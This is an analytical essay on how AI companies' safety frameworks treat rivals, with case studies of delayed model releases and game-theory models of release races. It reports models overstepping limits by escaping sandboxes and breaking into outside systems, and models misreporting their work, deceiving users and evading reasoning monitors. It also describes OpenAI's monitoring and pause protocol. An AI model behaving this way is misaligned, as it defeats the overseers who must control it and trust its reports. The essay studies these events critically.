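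Their conclusion assumes that Anthropic was never likely to pause, which they say they already believed. That became less certain in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to wait. Anthropic called this a precaution and not a response to any incident, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy implied, and Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Still, since Anthropic could delay for six weeks on its own, it could have promised a delay of that length without requiring rivals to do the same.

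Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic made a promise and withdrew it, in the ordinary sense of those words. Nobody can now test whether the old text would have held back a dangerous model.

### Going ahead because others have

The new policy also has a procedure for the case that Appendix A leaves open. If Anthropic concludes that models like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that others already pose, it has four extra duties. It must set out what it knows about how its present and future models compare with competitors' in abilities and safeguards, and explain how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

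Anthropic includes all of this in a Risk Report, which it publishes with redactions every three to six months. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then notify the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This is a better safeguard than the old footnote, which required no separate approval. But Risk Reports follow their own schedule rather than accompanying each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not expressly require that analysis to include the comparison with rivals. Customers might therefore use a model for months before the public could read why rivals' behaviour had justified its release. Anthropic also decides what counts as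 a partial role and what counts as a major one.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic discussed both absolute and marginal risk. It rated the overall risk from automated research as low, and the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible, so it had less need to base its case on what others were doing. It still argued that the benefits of its position at the frontier justified continuing, citing benefits such as its support for some safety laws and the information it publishes. Mowshowitz thought the company could not be objective about this. But he wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, because this one disclosed several embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept private.

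### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI approaches careless rivals from the other direction. Its 2025 framework, whose ordinary procedure requires adequate safeguards before the release of a dangerous model, also describes when OpenAI could require less. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not have comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then lower its requirements in that area of risk on four conditions:

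1. It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to back up that claim.

If OpenAI cannot find out what a competitor has built, it cannot use the clause, and its ordinary requirements still apply. But the same uncertainty could release Anthropic from its promise to wait while it is ahead.

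Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the 2025 framework by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI's third condition only partly addresses that worry. Suppose, with invented scores, that three developers have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. Once the weakest releases its model, the other two could both drop to 4 and still be more protective. A newcomer at 1 would allow them to drop again. The condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards whenever a less protective rival releases a model. Only the first condition could stop the decline, and OpenAI has not defined a "meaningful" increase in risk.

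Williams and colleagues doubt that any company could establish the facts. It would have to measure a competitor's model against its own threshold, judge safeguards that the competitor may keep confidential, and estimate the effect on total risk. Companies struggle to measure even their own models against their thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter ASL-3 measures because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company is also a biased judge of its rivals, because it has a commercial incentive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate theirs.

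Other industries use comparisons of this kind to raise standards. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. They also describe a legal risk that might restrain companies more than the conditions do: a developer that recognised a danger, built safeguards and later weakened them could hardly tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable.

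OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Using it would require a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI seems to have made none by early December 2026. In its best-documented decision of the year, it instead delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards. OpenAI may never use the clause in its present form, since it is rewriting the whole framework.

### Softer wording elsewhere

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, openly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models. Of these, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's explained the reasoning in any detail.

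Google DeepMind was the most direct in its February 2025 version, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that it may adjust its recommended level of protection against theft if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than lowering safeguards against misuse, because a thief gains little from stealing what is already available. DeepMind also warned that some measures would have limited social value unless the entire field applied them.

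Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this test means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the critical level, because the other could enable the same attack. Meta would not need to lower any requirement or announce anything, because the requirement would never have applied. Under OpenAI's clause, the company at least has to decide openly to lower its requirements. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

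Microsoft and Amazon use weaker forms of the same idea. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond published research and existing tools such as internet search. Those existing tools might include other companies' models. Williams and colleagues did not list xAI among the companies with such wording. xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted queries does not depend on what competitors release.

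### Which clauses delay a release and which hasten it

Whether a clause delays or hastens a release depends on what the company would have done without it. Anthropic's first two scenarios can only delay a release, because version 3 contains no general duty to wait. If the old pledge were still in force, a rule that ended the wait when the lead disappeared would hasten releases. The table therefore compares each clause with the rest of its framework.

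| Clause | What matters about rivals | Possible effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI | Delay only: OpenAI stops competing |
| Anthropic's Appendix A, in the lead | Nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | Delay only |
| Anthropic's Appendix A, competitors with strong safety measures | All close competitors can show that risk is contained | Delay only |
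| Anthropic's Appendix A, one better safeguard | A competitor has a better safeguard at an affordable cost | Delay only, and none promised |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure | Other models already pose much of the risk | Hasten only, with extra approval if this plays a major role |
| Anthropic's earlier exit, 2023 to February 2026 | From October 2024: a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Hasten only |
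| OpenAI's adjustment clause, 2025 | A competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Hasten only |
| Google DeepMind's security provision, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | Hasten only |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" test, 2025 | Another model would make the same attack possible | Hasten only |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's uplift tests, 2025 | Existing tools already give similar help | Hasten only |

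## What happened when companies held models back?

Since 2022, developers have publicly held back a major AI model over safety concerns at least five times. A published safety framework clearly required the delay in only one of those cases, GPT-6 Astra. In the others, managers seem to have chosen to wait, and how competitors might react was the reason in only one case.

### The first Claude, 2022

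Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic had announced no launch date and did not cite a failed test in explaining the delay. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the company had feared that a launch would start an arms race with other developers and leave too little time to build AI systems safely.

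*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *Time*, dates Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back to the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 staff. Anthropic continued its internal safety tests, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, a little over half a year after the decision. Amodei says Anthropic could release its model then because another company had launched first, so the race had already started.

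This is close to the "wait while ahead" rule, although Anthropic had not written it down. The safety tests may have affected the date, but Amodei doesn't say so.

Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months". Perrigo's dates suggest it gained about three months at most, since ChatGPT set off the race anyway. Amodei believes Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, and Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision to hold the model back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

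Many people concerned with AI safety took Anthropic's decision to hold a model back as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. But the decision didn't commit Anthropic to staying behind the best public models. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable publicly available model.

### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights in early summer 2025 but postponed the release twice. Sam Altman, its chief executive, attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected research result, so that delay had little to do with safety. The second came on 11 July, days before the new launch date. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas, and OpenAI stressed that it could not take the weights back after releasing them.

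OpenAI seems to have wanted more evidence before taking an irreversible step, which is a good reason to delay even when every result so far is acceptable. It did not report a failed test.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, introduced its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, in the same week. A company that judged its releases by marginal risk could have cited Kimi K2 as a reason to go ahead, but OpenAI did not publicly do so.

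OpenAI released the weights as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, 25 days after the second postponement. As a test, its researchers had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its High threshold. The company's framework calls for roughly this kind of test before an open-weight release, so a written rule may have contributed to the delay. But the framework does not set a length for the testing, and Altman did not say it required the extra weeks.

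### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company set no date for a public launch.

On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding a programme for vetted security workers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They would get a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. Both companies were choosing users by who they were, but OpenAI was letting in far more.

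Access to Mythos widened in stages. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The US government then cut off both Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's line for general customers, in June, according to a blog post, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Access returned in July with the government involved. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general customers and reserved Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had chosen.

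The public therefore waited about two months for a weaker version and still did not have the full one by September. The delay was mostly a limit on who could use the model. It had no fixed end date, and Anthropic could widen access whenever it trusted its safeguards or the new users enough.

Anthropic's safety framework probably did not require any of this, since it promises to delay only models that could automate AI research. The June cut-off is the only interruption among these five cases that a government imposed, and it did not depend on a company rule.

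### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

A security incident involving other models and the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra itself both delayed Astra. Accounts of the delay often treat the two as a single event.

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

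The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks, receives rewards for good results and learns to work independently for long periods. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

The evaluation results came in early August. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that the company expanded its testing before any release. OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House.

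| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest run | |
| 7 August | Says it cannot rule out the Critical level; pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security | |
| 14 August | | Anthropic says it does not need to pause |
| 18 August | Publishes its statement on pacing development | |
| 28 August | Restarts the large training run | |
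| 1 September | Classifies Astra as Critical and calls its safeguards sufficient | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Google and Meta also announce model updates that week |

According to the 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and other internal networks, so that a single break-in could not give a model access to either. It also removed shared services that a model might exploit. A significant share of the work involving Astra stayed paused while engineers moved it to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

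OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest, so some runs with access to tools went unmonitored. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

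OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen less demanding measures.

The statement gave no date for restarting the largest run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted the next day. OpenAI restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, nine days later, on 28 August. OpenAI said it had put new safety and security requirements in place first. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

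OpenAI restarted the run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, the level at which its framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. If the new requirements counted as that specification, OpenAI complied, but outsiders had only OpenAI's summary of those requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had the evidence it needed to classify Astra. During one test, the model found two previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. It also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

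The company said Astra's safeguards were nonetheless good enough for release, noting that Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every customer use of Astra that involved tools.

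The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through software suppliers, according to Mint. This is consistent with OpenAI's favourable figures, since a model can behave better in most situations and worse in one, but it makes the company's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" less reassuring. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the US government also tested the model and asked for no changes.

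OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would get it "in the coming days". As with Mythos, OpenAI put the strictest limits on the most advanced hacking abilities, which only a small group of testers could use at first, and released the rest of the model sooner.

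The launch came 27 days after the August announcement. OpenAI had never published a planned date, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was delay. Without the Critical finding, the model might have launched in mid-August, or it might not have been ready until September anyway.

### "OpenAI blinks first"

The pause put OpenAI publicly at odds with Anthropic. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this something of a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

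Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Both companies could have been right, because whether a developer needs to pause depends on its own models and security. Altman had said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. They had not broken out of a sandbox, because staff had accidentally given them internet access. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of what the models can do than a breakout would be, but it still casts doubt on the company's ability to contain a dangerous model. It doesn't prove that Anthropic needed a pause, though it weakens the argument that the company's safeguards made one unnecessary.

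OpenAI had other reasons to slow down besides its framework. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and argued that more researchers would leave without a pause. Both companies were also preparing to go public. The security work was still real, but these other motives could be weaker the next time OpenAI faces the same choice.

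Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and not that they delay for a fixed period. Freedman was less sure that developers would take that time. He expected the length and quality of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

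Some competitors appear to have moved faster in the meantime. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Meta's acceleration.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed in September, when both chief executives called for slower development across the industry. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. In the same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. The shortage gave OpenAI a commercial reason to welcome a slower pace too, but it came after the launch and so cannot explain the August delay.

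When Anthropic postponed pre-training for six weeks in November, it presented the delay as a precaution, not as an admission that its position in August was mistaken.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. It dropped the plan on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within its authorised task or accurately tell users what work it had done.

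In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also misreported its actions and was more deceptive than its predecessor, but it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks. These results may be connected, because a model rewarded in training for finishing difficult work may also learn to continue when it should stop and ask. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

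OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores or the standard that the model failed to meet. Its 2025 framework has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models at this level of hacking ability, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra under the same requirement a few weeks earlier. The decision on 6.1 therefore looks like a judgement by managers about how well a product should behave.

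No published rule forced OpenAI's decision, which makes it more impressive in one way. But it was also easier than it looks, because business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to decide as it did. It might not have that commercial reason with a model that behaves well for its users but could help somebody build a weapon.

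The hold did not cover OpenAI's smaller model, Sol. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the company upgraded it to GPT-6.1 at the developer conference.

A separate incident had already stopped much of OpenAI's research. On 20 September, an experimental agent that was supposed to train offline exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run.

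Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after a highest-priority alert. OpenAI may have given this alert a lower priority, in which case the limit did not apply. Otherwise, staff took too long to act on an alert that the detectors had correctly raised. Either way, the company was not yet stopping dangerous activity as quickly as readers of its August statement would expect.

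OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most powerful models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it later said that pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. If so, OpenAI did not make its pause conditional on what rivals did, because it lacked the information to do so.

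Competitors gained ground that autumn. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed Astra on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cost developers less at launch. OpenAI had no stronger public model until November.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than they would have with an October launch.

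Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI said in September it would fix the problem by keeping the same base model, investigating the root cause, and using reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. By November, OpenAI was also requiring safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and said this was slowing its releases. It had also cut its most advanced training off from the live internet. Teams of its strongest models now regularly try to break out so that engineers can find the weak points.

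These are mostly changes to how OpenAI develops models in general, and it is less clear what changed in the model itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems when it launched GPT-6.2. If the pause covered the new Astra, OpenAI had limited time to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the model's performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, the last version the public had used, not with the version OpenAI shelved.

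The safety results are mixed. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, although most of its alignment scores barely changed. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI adjusted how the model handles high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to trick.

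Leaving out known obstacles is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model may have had a much milder form of the problem, and OpenAI may have been right to accept it. But without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI considerable credit for the September decision, but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies equally to GPT-6.2, which attracted less attention as a safety decision because OpenAI released the model. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He invited Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he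 said about slowing down.

### Rules, choices and the length of the delays

The table compares the five cases. For GPT-6 Astra, it covers the release delay but not the training pause. OpenAI chose to pause training after the Hugging Face incident, although its framework did not clearly require it.

| Model | Planned release | Condition behind the delay | Length | Required or chosen | What ended it |
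|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | None announced | Rival: fear of starting a race | Just over half a year | Chosen | A rival's launch |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | June, then mid-July 2025 | Safety, for the second delay: more tests before an irreversible step | 25 days from the second postponement | Probably chosen | Further testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None announced | Safety: hacking ability | About two months to a safer public version | Probably chosen | A more restricted version |
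| GPT-6 Astra | None announced | Safety: possible Critical hacking ability | 27 days from the announcement | Required | OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Safety: deception and exceeding authorisation | 50 days to a replacement | Chosen | A new model |

The first Claude is the only delayed model whose release date was clearly decided by what rivals did. It also had the longest delay before a public release, and its developer seems to have been the least worried about a particular fault in its model. Competitors launched models during the later delays too, but no company publicly gave those launches as a reason to stop waiting.

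GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a written rule can affect a release. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before it built the model, so once evaluators could not rule that level out, managers would have had to ignore their own published document to carry on as normal. No written rule prevented them from releasing GPT-6.1. They could have judged its behaviour good enough, launched it in October, and described its faults in a system card, much as they did with Astra's reduced monitorability in September.

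Cases in which a company considered a delay and decided against it are underrepresented here, because companies usually have no reason to mention them. They have good reason to announce that they held a model back, especially after a damaging incident. The five public delays are therefore weak evidence of how often a bad result leads to a delay.

The safety delays were also short. OpenAI took 25 to 50 days to publish a model or find a replacement, and Anthropic had a safer version of Mythos ready in about two months. None of these companies has yet had to withhold its best model for a year over a fault it couldn't fix while competitors sold something comparable.

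## Does competition push releases too early, and could rival conditions correct this?

Economists who have modelled AI releases mostly conclude that competition makes developers release too early when being first is worth a lot. They also find that a rival condition can help, but only if competitors can quickly notice and respond when a developer releases early. There is less evidence from real launches, and much of it comes from anonymous testers.

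### The rush to be first

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyses two firms that start developing similar AI systems at the same time and must each choose a release date. Qi assumes that a system's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and that better systems cause less harm. The first firm to release gets more than half of the market. Profits are worth less the later they arrive, so neither firm would wait forever even without a rival.

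A firm with no competitor would keep improving its system until the gain from further work was no longer worth the wait. But if two competing firms plan to release on the same day, either can take the larger share of the market by releasing slightly earlier, and the other can then release earlier still. They stop moving their dates forward only when the system would be so unfinished that releasing it first is worth no more than releasing a good one second.

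In Qi's main numerical example, the first firm gets 70 percent of the market. The best release date for society is 2.64, in abstract units of time, and a firm without a rival would release at 2.40. Two competing firms release at 0.38, when the system has reached about a third of its maximum quality. This date depends heavily on the first firm's share. With nothing else changed, Qi's formula would put the release at about 0.72 for a 60 percent share and 0.08 for a 90 percent share.

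Qi then compares four policies. In the table, welfare is the systems' value to customers minus the harm they cause, so a negative figure means the releases do more harm than good.

| Policy | Release date | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitment that firms cannot break | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |
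| Mandatory waiting period of 0.19, as Qi calculates it | 0.38, with a worse system | −1.144 |

The tax closes only about half of the gap because it makes firms pay for harm without removing the reward for beating a rival. A minimum standard removes that reward, since no firm can release before meeting it, but a regulator has to know where to set it. The voluntary commitment does almost as well only because Qi assumes it is binding. If firms can break it freely, they release at 0.38 again.

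Qi claims that a mandatory waiting period makes things worse. Under this policy, a firm would declare its system finished, stop improving it, and then wait to release it. Qi argues that firms would declare earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release less developed systems on the same date as before. The equations in Qi's appendix do not support this. The wait postpones the profits of the leader and the follower equally, so it does not affect the comparison between them. In the example, firms would declare at 0.38, as before, and release the same system at about 0.57, which is very slightly better than no policy.

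If firms could instead keep improving the system during the wait, they could start a short waiting period early and still release when they otherwise would have. That is a reason to doubt that waiting periods help much, but it doesn't show that they backfire.

A deeper problem is that Qi assumes a better system is also a safer one. In Qi's figures, a monopolist that cares only about profit achieves almost the best possible result for society, because perfecting the product also makes it safe. Fixing some faults does make a product both better and safer, as with GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its work. But a model that gets better at hacking becomes more dangerous unless someone builds safeguards, and customers may not pay extra for those. Ending the race would therefore reduce such dangers less than Qi's figures suggest.

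Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch now, which reveals whether the firm's technology is safe, or test privately first, which gives a less certain answer. Because their systems are similar, each firm also learns about its own system from the other's launch. If private tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other take the risk of launching first, and sometimes neither launches even though both would profit if they did.

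Choi and colleagues find that, at a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the probability that the technology is unsafe is fairly low and hold back too much when it is higher. When the probability is higher still, no firm would launch early, with or without competition. A larger first-mover advantage and greater similarity between the two systems both make a rush more likely.

Some of these rushes happen only because each firm expects the other to launch, which Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. Each firm would prefer to wait if it were sure the other would, so an exchange of promises should be most useful in these cases. However, Choi and colleagues assume a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm, which isn't true of open-weight models.

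### Two firms and eight weeks

An invented example shows why promises are harder to keep when the incentive to rush is stronger. Two firms have each finished a model and can either release it now or test it for eight more weeks. The numbers are the firms' payoffs, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Second firm tests | Second firm releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm tests** | 50, 50 | 20, 65 |
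| **First firm releases now** | 65, 20 | 35, 35 |

If the second firm tests, the first gets 65 by releasing now and 50 by testing. If the second releases now, the first gets 35 by releasing now and 20 by testing. Releasing now is better for the first firm either way, and the second firm faces the same payoffs. Both therefore release now and get 35 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested.

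In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, use a table of this form to identify five factors that affect how likely firms are to cooperate. One is trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other will cooperate. The other four are the payoffs in the table's four outcomes, such as how much a firm gains by betraying a partner and how much it loses by being the only one to cooperate.

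In this example, a firm gains more by releasing without testing even if it trusts its rival to test. Suppose the first firm thinks the second will test with probability *p*. Testing is then worth 20 + 30*p* on average and releasing without testing is worth 35 + 30*p*, so releasing is worth 15 more whatever *p* is. The firm will test only if the payoffs change. A fine of more than 15 for releasing an untested model would be enough, as would an equivalent risk of losing a lawsuit.

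Askell and colleagues argued, roughly, that drug companies don't compete by skipping safety tests because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive to sell. They thought the same pressures were weaker for AI companies, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is. They also acknowledged that the advantage of being first might be small. Later entrants can learn from the first firm's mistakes, and some research finds that they often do better.

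### "I wait while you wait"

A conditional promise can change the payoffs without a regulator. Suppose each firm announces that it will test for the full eight weeks as long as the other does, and will release immediately if the other releases. A firm that releases early then has the market to itself only until its rival responds. If its payoff is 35 plus 30 times the fraction of the eight weeks that the rival takes to respond, the result is as follows.

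| Weeks until the rival responds | Payoff from releasing early | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 50 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 50 |
| 8 | 65 | 50 |

Cheating is worthwhile only if the response takes more than four weeks. This limit gets shorter as the reward for being first grows. If an unanswered early release were worth 80 instead of 65, the limit would be about two weeks and five days.

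The threat is believable because, once the first firm has released, the rival does better by following than by staying behind. But if the threat fails to deter the first firm, the public faces two untested models instead of one. A rival that had promised to release only when safe would have kept its own model off the market.

A public launch is easy to notice, so a rival with a finished model might respond within days, but one that is three months from having a comparable model can't respond in four weeks. If a firm keeps to the agreed date but secretly skips half of the tests, rivals may never respond.

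None of the companies' published clauses works quite like this. Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead gives rivals no reason to wait, because the promise lapses when any rival catches up, whether or not that rival is careful. Its promise to match competitors with strong safety measures comes closer, because a rival that abandoned its own protections would free Anthropic to proceed.

OpenAI's adjustment clause is also a kind of threat, since OpenAI might weaken its own safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without any. But the clause's conditions, though good for safety, would make OpenAI's response too slow and uncertain to deter anyone.

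### How fast and how trusting

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why firms that would all prefer to stop might fail to do so.

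In one analysis, two firms advance a technology that may cause a disaster, and each chooses when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the race can also sustain itself forever, in which case disaster is eventually certain.

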